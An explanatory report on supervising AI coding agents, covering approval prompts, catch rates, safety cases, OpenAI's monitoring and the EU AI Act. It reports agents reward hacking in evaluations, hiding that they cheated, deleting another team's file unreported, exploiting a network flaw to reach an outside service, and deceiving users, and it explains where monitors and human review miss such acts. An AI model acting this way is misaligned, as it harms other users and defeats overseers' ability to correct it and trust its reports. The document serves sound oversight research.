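# Who Supervises Deployed AI Agents, and Why It Matters

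## What does supervising an AI agent involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal a person has set, using tools to do things such as run commands or edit files. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent told to repair a program opens the files, makes a change, checks the result and tries again, sometimes taking dozens of steps before it reports back. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, as the AI company Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but its working definition is also based on tools that let the system act. Because an agent acts, its mistakes can delete a file or send a payment, whereas a chatbot's mistakes would only misinform.

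Companies and lawmakers therefore usually want a supervisor, a person who will notice the agent's mistakes and stop them. Some laws rely on the supervisor, and so may a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The supervisor is usually also trying to get the agent to finish a piece of work.

Most of what researchers know about supervising agents comes from programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that Anthropic sampled from its business customers' traffic, and no other field exceeded a few percent. The sample counts calls, not customers, so it somewhat overstates the share of long coding jobs. Still, a coding task is the natural example to follow from start to finish.

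### One task and five chances to step in

Suppose a developer maintains the program that calculates delivery charges for an online shop. Three of the program's tests, which are small automatic checks that compare its answers with the right ones, are failing. She opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and types "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic, the agent will probably run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again, using each result to decide what to do next. It works with her access throughout, so it can run any command she could type.

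The developer can first intervene before the agent acts, when she sets its permissions. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Looser modes let it edit files in the project folder without asking, or skip nearly all requests for approval. A setting that lets actions go ahead without asking the supervisor is generally called auto-approve. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control for its agent, Codex. A sandbox, or restricted environment, by default keeps the agent off the network and lets it write only in the project folder, while an approval policy determines when it must ask to go further. The developer may not make these choices herself. Garner Health set one default mode for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

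She can also ask for a plan first. In plan mode, the agent reads and explores but normally doesn't change the program's files until she approves its proposal. The replies Anthropic offers her include approving the plan, approving it but confirming each edit, and asking the agent to keep planning. She can also edit the plan herself. Reviewing the plan lets her catch a misunderstanding with little effort. For example, the agent might plan to change the expected answers in the three tests, which would make them pass but leave the shop charging the wrong amount.

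Once work begins, the agent may send its supervisor many permission prompts, each asking her to approve one action before the agent takes it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 went beyond the sandbox and would each have interrupted somebody. According to the paper, users also approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise or are weary. This weariness is called approval fatigue, a decline in attention after repeated requests for approval.

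Both companies now offer an automatic action check, in which a separate AI model allows or blocks each action instead of a prompt asking the user to decide. Anthropic has made this the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions. A developer who installs the current version and keeps the default settings will see few approval prompts, so she has to do more of her supervising in other ways.

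While an agent is running, its supervisor can watch the log, press a key to cancel whatever the agent is doing, or type a correction that takes effect at the next step. But she doesn't have to watch, and the log may be long. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, cites a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their steps meant reading 7,230 words.

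Finally, the developer checks the result. She reads the changed lines and can roll them back, because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it. These copies can't undo what the agent did to a database or a live website. A result can also look correct even though the agent used a bad method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists asked an agent to average the walking speed of a group of fruit flies. The agent used the speed of just one fly, which happened to be close to the average, so the number looked right and only checking the procedure revealed the shortcut.

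In a team, somebody else may also review the result. On the code-sharing platform GitHub, programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect before it joins the main version. If a project requires approvals, the person who asked GitHub's own agent, Copilot, for a change can approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells the team to find another reviewer, so a colleague who had no part in choosing or instructing the agent becomes its supervisor. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that, since September 2026, an AI reviewer's approval can count toward the required number if the team switches that option on.

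### Wanting the work done and doubting it

For most of the run, then, one person is both the agent's user and its supervisor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a user who pursues her own goal through the agent while also granting permissions, judging its accuracy and trying to foresee what could go wrong. The developer at the online shop wants three passing tests before lunch, but as supervisor she should suspect that the passing tests are worthless, and acting on any doubt takes time away from her own task.

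This kind of conflict existed before AI agents. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who appear less qualified, the two duties conflict. An agent's user faces the same kind of conflict many times a day, over smaller matters.

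### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and her co-authors, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can reliably do that. They give four conditions, and define a supervisor as effective if and only if all four hold.

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing fails the test.
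- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would avert it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and follow through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. A job so dull that any normal mind would wander fails here.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving the interests of users and others their due.

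The paper treats the first three conditions together as moral responsibility, so it also defines effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, a supervisor who could not have understood what she was approving an agent to do is not morally responsible for the harm that follows. Yet Passi and Singh warn that such users tend to become "moral crumple zones", people who are in a better position to take the blame than to prevent the harm.

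Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help or hinder each condition, and group them by whether they concern the technical design, the individual or the surroundings. When an agent is used in a workplace, the employer largely determines the surroundings.

| Condition | What the tool contributes | What depends on the person | What depends on the employer or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ways to stop, override or undo; adjustable operation | Training, expertise | Time pressure harms it |
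| Epistemic access | Understandable workings, readable inputs and outputs, a shortlist of cases to review | Training, expertise, conscientiousness, motivation; exhaustion and automation bias harm it | Good job design, a chance to form one's own view, accountability; time pressure harms it |
| Self-control | Nothing listed | Training, conscientiousness, motivation; exhaustion and automation bias harm it | Good job design, accountability |
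| Fitting intentions | Nothing listed | Training, conscientiousness, motivation; exhaustion and automation bias harm it | Good job design; role conflict harms them; accountability can cut either way |

The two gaps in the tool column matter most for the question of who supervises, because an agent's maker can supply a stop key and a readable log but has much less influence over whether the person at the keyboard pays attention or cares. The employer has some influence, since it sets deadlines and pays for training, which is in the person column only because it changes the person. Accountability may help or hurt supervision. Someone who must file a report each time she overrules the system may check its output more carefully, or she may stop overruling it.

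The table is based on argument and earlier psychology, and its authors acknowledge that some of the links still need empirical research. Whether those two cells should be empty is also open to dispute. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same four conditions to the design of screens and controls. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests from supervising badly, but argues that satisfying and motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely, and an interface can contribute to that.

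It is harder to say how much knowledge is "enough", because that depends on the context, and Sterz and her co-authors deliberately leave it vague. The conditions therefore cannot be used to predict how many mistakes a given supervisor will stop. They are more useful for working out afterwards why a supervisor stopped so few.

### Measuring how well a supervisor does

Catch rate is the share of bad outputs or actions that a reviewer stops; the rest are misses. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 refused the command and 910 missed it, a catch rate of 13.6%.

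A false alarm is a correct output or safe action that a reviewer wrongly rejects, as when the developer refuses a harmless command because she does not recognise it. Catch rates mean little without false alarm rates, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also blocks all the correct work. An approval rate can't replace either measure, because it doesn't show whether the reviewer refused the right actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. If 3 in every 100 commands were bad, a user who refused only those three would have a 97% approval rate, and so would a user who refused three harmless commands and approved all the bad ones.

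Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. For example, the developer approves a wrong tax rate in the agent's code that she would have spotted in her own. Sterz and colleagues point out that reliable systems make this bias worse, because it is rational to focus elsewhere when a system is nearly always right. Deskilling, which happens more slowly, is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. A developer who no longer writes pricing code may eventually be unable to judge it.

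A selection effect is a difference between a group and the wider population caused by how people entered or left the group. For instance, developers who use agents every week because they like them may review an agent's work differently from developers in general. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers chosen for their experience and at least weekly use of agents. The researchers expect people outside that group to find supervision harder.

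### Volunteers, mandated users and people who get the job by default

People become supervisors of agents in different ways. Volunteers choose to use agents. Mandated users work with AI because their employer requires it or counts it in performance reviews. Others just end up with the job, such as a colleague who must approve a Copilot pull request. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who partly fits this last group. The developer's team had asked another team to connect the agent, and that other team had probably chosen the model and set it up.

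How someone came to supervise an agent may affect the conditions in the two rows where the tool contributes nothing. A volunteer plausibly brings motivation and a good knowledge of the agent's habits, but she may like it too much to doubt it. A mandated user may doubt it readily but see no reason to spend an afternoon checking whether the doubt is justified. A reviewer by default may lack both the enthusiasm and the background. These are guesses until someone measures catch rates in each group, which is harder because the groups overlap. The developer at the online shop, for example, might have installed an agent at home out of curiosity a year before her employer began to count agent use in her appraisal. She may also have to approve a pull request that a colleague's agent wrote, in a part of the program she has never seen, on the same afternoon that she fixes her three tests.

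## What do safety cases and laws assume about the supervisor?

Safety cases and laws rarely distinguish between the developer who installed an agent out of curiosity, the one whose manager insisted on it, and the colleague who found its pull request waiting for her approval. They refer to a user or a reviewer and rely on that person to supervise the agent. The extent of this reliance is easier to see in a safety case than in a law, because anyone writing a safety case has to explain what each safeguard contributes.

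### How a safety case counts on a reviewer

A safety case starts from a claim about a system in a particular use, such as "this agent will not cause serious harm when our staff use it on our code". Its writers split that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence like test results, experiments or records of past incidents. They also write down their assumptions. A critic can then challenge one claim at a time and see what happens to the main claim if a smaller one fails.

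AI companies are still some way from this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

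Suppose the online shop's agent makes 50 changes a year that would overcharge customers, and the program's tests stop 40 of them. If the shop promises in its safety case that no more than two will reach customers, the person who reviews the agent's work has to stop at least eight of the remaining ten. The safety case therefore needs evidence that she can catch 80% of the overcharges the tests miss. Her record on errors in general isn't enough, because the errors the tests miss are probably harder to spot than the ones they stop. If she catches only three of the ten, seven reach customers and the safety case fails.

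The supervisor's contribution also depends on whether she checks all of the agent's actions or only those an automatic safeguard flags. Suppose a monitoring program flags 90% of an agent's bad actions (these figures are invented too). If she inspects everything and catches 20% of what the program missed, the total caught rises to 92%. If she sees only the flagged cases, she can't find anything the program missed, and when she upholds 80% of the correct alerts and dismisses the rest, the total falls to 72%. She may still be useful for clearing false alarms that would otherwise hold up good work, but the safety case can't count her review as an extra chance to catch an error.

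Some outlines of safety cases don't mention the reviewer at all. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is concerned with models that try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
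2. Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer's own staff were using it.
4. Somebody or something would detect subversive reasoning.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a developer can only know that its monitoring found no attempts, and how reassuring that is depends on the catch rate, the share of attempts that monitoring detects. If monitoring has a 50% chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, and a model makes three attempts, there is a one in eight chance that monitoring detects none of them. Apollo's wording of the fourth claim does not specify whether the detector is a program or a person, so a developer who relies on a person would have to supply that person's catch rate separately.

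### The people in OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards around the company's most capable models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports four layers in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains the model to behave as its developers intend, restricts the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for abnormal behaviour so it can intervene. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can step in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitoring now covers most uses of these models, including every internal use that involves tools.

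People supervise agents at several points, and one of these supervisors is the agent's own user. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, its automatic action check, which according to 日本時事新聞 hands potentially dangerous actions back to the user. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that a monitor can pause long sessions with one OpenAI system, and the user then reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. The final decision on cases the software found suspicious therefore goes to the person who most wants the work finished. Whether this protects anyone depends on how often users let a harmful action go ahead. It would be rash to assume that they seldom do, since only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command.

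OpenAI also has staff who investigate the alerts from its monitoring of internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that these reviewers see only the interactions that the monitor flags, so they can't catch what it misses. Less than 0.1% of the traffic goes unmonitored. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and so needed human review.

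The same article reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, and others they hadn't. This is fairly close to a comparison of supervisors and software in everyday work, and the supervisors do worse. But an employee who notices a mistake may fix it without reporting it, and some of the additional flags may have been false alarms. The comparison also leaves out errors that both missed. It suggests that a company shouldn't rely on staff reports alone, but it doesn't provide a figure for the share of errors humans catch that could be used in a safety case.

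On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise found a flaw in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's system now stops a job without waiting for a person to decide when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. A central control can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order.

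OpenAI doesn't assume that a person checks each action during training. It controls research models more strictly partly because training involves a great many operations that nobody looks at individually. When a model is ready to move from research to staff use, or from staff use to the public, a safety review assesses the model and its safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decision to move it. The reviewers judge evidence about the agent, which may include evidence about how well its users supervise it.

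### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act describes the supervisor more fully. Article 14 covers the design of a system for human oversight, and Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. These requirements apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, largely on the basis of their purpose. Under the Act, the personnel manager in Sterz and colleagues' example would be a supervisor, because software that filters job applications is high-risk, but the developer whose agent repairs a delivery-charge program would not.

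Under Article 14, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
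- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 tells the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. These requirements match some of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Authority and a working stop button give the supervisor causal power, while competence and interpretable output give her epistemic access. The requirements only partly cover self-control, through awareness of automation bias. A developer can know that people trust reliable machines too much and still approve her ninety-eighth prompt of the day without reading it. Neither article requires fitting intentions. An employer could satisfy the wording of Article 26 with a trained and authorised employee who resents the task, or with one who likes the system too much to doubt it.

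The Act also doesn't set a minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for listing what supervisors must be able to do while barely addressing whether they can realistically do it at each decision. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that Article 14 and the Act's provision on AI literacy both assume a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. It points out that a law can guarantee someone the chance to intervene without guaranteeing that she can still tell when she should. This is an opinion piece, but the wording of Article 14 does leave this gap. It requires providers to make oversight possible but doesn't require anyone to show how many errors that oversight stops.

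Article 14 requires more than one supervisor only when a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. At least two competent, trained and authorised people must then normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would catch 30% of false matches and they err independently, together they would catch 51%, but the second person adds nothing if the same lookalikes fool them both. A company that counted on the 51% figure would need evidence that its reviewers err independently.

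Companies do not have to comply with these two articles yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

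An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators don't accept a token human review as a way around the rule. The reviewer needs the power to reverse the machine's decision and enough expertise to assess all the relevant information. This standard again describes a qualified person but doesn't require measuring her performance.

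### How often agents cheat

The number of errors that get past a supervisor depends on her catch rate and on how often the agent goes wrong, which varies enormously between models. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. An agent cheats if it tampers with whatever scores its work, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

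| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be above or below those of several models with similar scores, though it would still be far from Grok 4.7's. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. An average over 25 scenarios can hide where a model cheats. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, as would one that cheated 4% of the time in every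 scenario. A supervisor could learn when to watch the first model, but the second might cheat in any scenario.

In one test case, a user asked an agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it didn't report this. To object, the user supervising it would have had to read the log and know, or find out, that the file mattered to somebody else.

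Asking the agent may not help much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, CyberScoop reports, and when a user challenged them, fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong. AISI's rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and models were different, but a supervisor who relied on the agent's own summary could easily miss the behaviour found in both.

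The full record of the agent's steps is more dependable than the user's review. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it. For those five incidents, a safety case should have relied on monitoring the record rather than on the user looking carefully.

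### Whose catch rate counts

Suppose a company measures how well its staff catch an agent's errors by giving every employee the same test and averaging their catch rates. This average would be misleading if some people supervise far more sessions than others, since a heavy user's misses affect much more work. The company would need to weight each person's catch rate by the number of sessions they supervise.

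Let *d* be a person's catch rate and *w* the number of sessions she supervises in a week. To find the average per session, multiply each person's *d* by her *w*, add up the results and divide by the total number of sessions. This is the same as mean(*wd*) / mean(*w*). The covariance of *w* and *d*, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is by definition mean(*wd*) − mean(*w*) × mean(*d*). Substituting this into the first expression gives:

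**weighted mean = mean(*d*) + Cov(*w*, *d*) / mean(*w*)**

The first term is the simple average per person. The second corrects for who does the supervising. It is negative if the heaviest users tend to catch fewer errors than their colleagues, positive if they tend to catch more, and zero if everyone supervises equally or if use and catch rate are uncorrelated.

Here is an invented example with 100 employees.

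| Group | People | Sessions each per week | Total sessions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Colleagues | 80 | 5 | 400 | 30% |

The average catch rate per person is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. The mean number of sessions per person is 1,400 / 100 = 14. With catch rates written as fractions, the covariance is 2.2 − 14 × 0.26 = −1.44, and dividing by 14 gives a correction of about −0.10. The average catch rate per session is therefore about 16%. It is lower than the average per person because the enthusiasts, who catch 10% of errors, are one-fifth of the staff but supervise five-sevenths of the sessions.

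If the company ran an agent that cheated in 4.1% of sessions, it would have about 57 cases of cheating a week. A safety case that used the average per person would predict that 42 get through, but 48 actually would. With an agent that cheated in 0.8% of sessions, about nine would get through. In this example, switching to the better agent makes far more difference than correcting the average. However, the cheating rates come from Gray Swan's test scenarios, and ordinary work may offer fewer chances to cheat.

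The correction could also work in the company's favour. If the enthusiasts caught 30% and their colleagues 10%, the average would be 14% per person but about 24% per session. The correction is smaller when use is more even. With the original catch rates but only 10 sessions a week for each enthusiast, the average per session would be 23%, not far below 26%.

It may be more accurate to weight catch rates by errors than by sessions. If enthusiasts give their agents harder work, and each of their sessions contains twice as many errors as a colleague's, their catch rate should count twice as much per session. In the original example, the company's overall catch rate would then drop to about 13%. Where some errors are much more harmful than others, a safety case should weight them accordingly.

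The formula doesn't explain why heavy users might catch less. They may be people who trust agents, in which case the company could raise its overall catch rate to 26% by giving all 100 employees 14 sessions each. Or they may catch less because nobody can stay alert through 50 sessions a week. In that case, sharing out the work would improve the heavy users' catch rate but might lower the rate for their colleagues, whose load would nearly triple. The company would then have to measure everyone again.

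## Who ends up supervising agents?

A company needs to know who supervises its agent sessions before it can weight catch rates by sessions. Some of the heaviest users took up agents by choice and now don't want to work without them. This makes these users hard to study, as METR found when it tried to update an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Developers who won't work without AI

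METR's first experiment ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete a task when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and more people. The 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, worked on their own projects for $50 an hour (METR, 2026). Developers described each task before starting it, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took.

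Over more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR believes AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much more, mainly because of the people and tasks missing from them.

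A growing number of developers declined to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR doesn't say how many. Among those it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. One developer completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

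When developers withhold tasks from a study, the results can miss a large effect. For example, a developer might have ten four-hour tasks, and AI might halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. If she submits all ten, AI saves 15% of her time. If she withholds the three that AI speeds up because she would hate to do them by hand, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

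Lower pay also played a part. The first study paid $150 an hour, and some people who refused at $50 might have accepted at the old rate. Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI, but it didn't offer anyone the old rate for comparison.

The episode shows that some committed users would rather turn down paid work on tasks they chose themselves than do half of it without AI. It doesn't show whether they supervise well, because METR measured how long tasks took, not how many of the AI's mistakes the developers stopped. The only detail that bears directly on supervision is that some developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy. They can't have been following the agent's log closely, though they may still have checked the result carefully.

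Researchers who want to measure supervision could run into the same problem. If a study required everyone in the invented company of 100 employees to do half of their work by hand, and all 20 enthusiasts refused, it would measure only their colleagues' catch rate of 30%, nearly double the true average of about 16% per session. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of its developers and tasks, but that the missing developers probably include the most active adopters. An experiment that let everyone keep their agents and planted errors in the agents' work would give enthusiasts less reason to refuse.

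### Does knowing less about AI make people keener to use it?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it, so volunteers may not know more about AI than other people do. However, when the researchers asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the ones who knew more about AI.

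Most of the seven studies measured AI literacy with a quiz. In one, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI and then said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text as written). Each additional correct answer was associated with a score about 0.05 lower, so a student with ten more correct answers would score about half a point lower. Although 42% of the students failed an attention check, the result remained significant without them. A comparison of 27 countries showed the same pattern, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy.

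Tully and her co-authors attribute this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a love poem are more likely to feel awe when it does, and awe makes them want to use it. Yet in a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores thought AI was less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity.

If volunteers were mostly people in awe of a machine they didn't understand, they would lack some of the knowledge that effective oversight requires. But in the final study, of 1,006 people, the pattern held for tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities and reversed for tasks that seemed to need only qualities that people and machines share, such as logic. Fixing a calculation of delivery charges looks more like the second kind, so coding agents may attract people who know more about AI, though this is a guess because none of the seven studies looked at people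 supervising agents.

The most relevant study here has also been challenged. It asked 401 online workers how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months and averaged the five answers. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth*, reproduced the overall result from the same data, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. For writing assistants, the link with literacy was small and not statistically significant with demographic controls, but it was significant with the original study's controls. For the other four kinds, the link was strong with either set of controls, and a one-standard-deviation increase in literacy was associated with about one-third lower odds of having used such a tool.

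Most people had never used those four kinds of tool, so the result mainly reflects who had tried them at all. Someone who tries a meditation app once and someone who runs an agent 50 times a week both count as users, but the second person matters far more to a safety case. Inouzhe Valdes chose his split after the original results were known, and both analyses rely on people's memory of their own use. Even so, the data provide little evidence that people who know less about AI become its heaviest users.

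Workplace surveys that link AI literacy to positive attitudes don't necessarily contradict Tully and her co-authors, who also found that more knowledgeable people were less fearful, but not keener to use AI as a result. The business software company SAP reports in *The importance of AI literacy to AI adoption* that employees with higher AI literacy were far more likely to expect good outcomes and far less likely to feel fear. The kind of knowledge may matter too. In *Why (not) use AI* (2025), people with a better understanding of AI ethics found both personal and professional uses of AI less acceptable, while those with more practical AI skills were more confident in their judgments about personal uses. Someone who volunteers to supervise agents could easily have practical skills but little understanding of AI ethics.

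### How common are mandates?

Survey estimates of how common it is for employers to require AI use differ by a factor of nearly ten. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* cites a September 2025 survey by AI Resume Builder, in which 58% of 1,295 companies required "a certain number of employees" to use AI tools. *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), from the business site Founder Reports, describes the site's April 2026 survey of 2,078 American workers, in which only 6% said that their employer required AI use and another 2% said that their employer prohibited it.

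Both figures could be right. If 58 of 100 companies each required ten of their 100 employees to use AI, a survey of companies would find that 58% have a mandate, while a survey of all their workers would find that 5.8% (580 of 10,000) are under one. The company survey counts a firm that requires AI from one small team the same as a firm that requires it from everybody, so it can't be used to estimate the share of supervisors who are mandated users.

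The 6% figure probably leaves out workers whose employers reward AI use without formally requiring it, even though they are mandated users if their performance reviews count it. Some workers may also not know the rules, since 44% said that their employer had no clear AI policy or that they weren't sure whether it had one. Founder Reports recruited its respondents through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and they use AI much more than the random samples of employees that the polling company Gallup surveys. The table compares them with the Gallup survey of 23,717 employees described in Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026), and with newer figures from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

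| US workers who use AI at work | Gallup, February 2026, from Kemp | Founder Reports, April 2026 | Gallup, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 13% | 38% | 16% |
| Regularly (Gallup: a few times a week or more; Founder Reports: at least weekly) | 28% | 61% | 32% |
| At all (Gallup: a few times a year or more; Founder Reports: ever) | 50% | 89% | 53% |

Only the top row compares exactly the same thing, and it shows nearly three times as much use in the Prolific sample as in Gallup's two months earlier. Gallup's figures are the better guide to how many Americans use AI. The difference could distort the 6% in either direction, because frequent users may be more likely to work for companies that require AI, or less likely to notice a rule requiring what they already do.

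Gallup doesn't publish a figure for how many employees are required to use AI, but it does ask about encouragement. In August 2026, 49% of employees said that their organisation had integrated AI, and 26% said that it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. In May 2026, 36% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that their manager supported the team's use of it. Those employees were 1.7 times as likely as others to use AI at least a few times a week. Supportive managers may persuade people to use AI, or teams that already like AI may see their managers as supportive. These answers also don't show whether an employee could safely refuse to use it.

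Large companies also pressure employees to use AI in ways that would be hard to classify in any of these surveys. IT Brew reports that the consulting firm Accenture linked AI use to eligibility for promotion, according to a leaked memo to senior staff. It also cites a report in The Information that Meta's performance review system would track developers' use of AI and evaluate them on it. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company judges the "impact generated by these tools" and not how much people use them. If Meta counted use, a developer would gain by starting an agent even on a task she could do faster herself.

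The share of American workers under an explicit requirement in early 2026 was probably closer to 6% than to 58%, but the 6% figure leaves out people in the same situation as Accenture's senior staff. Neither survey separates agents from chatbots, so the share could be quite different among people who supervise agents.

### Getting the job by default

Many people become supervisors because AI takes over a task they used to do. For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) of MIT followed this change between 2023 and 2025 through dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies, most of them large and long established, in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. They found that workers moved from carrying out a task to supervising it across the uses of AI they studied.

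Some people end up supervising AI because they were already doing the work when the tool arrived, whether or not they were interested in AI. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, doctors and nurses had been answering a growing number of patients' messages. The hospital tried a tool that drafts the replies so that they would only have to edit them. An insurance company planned for its field staff to review information that AI had gathered and summarised, instead of searching the manuals themselves. In customer service, some employees who used to talk to customers now oversee a bot that does so.

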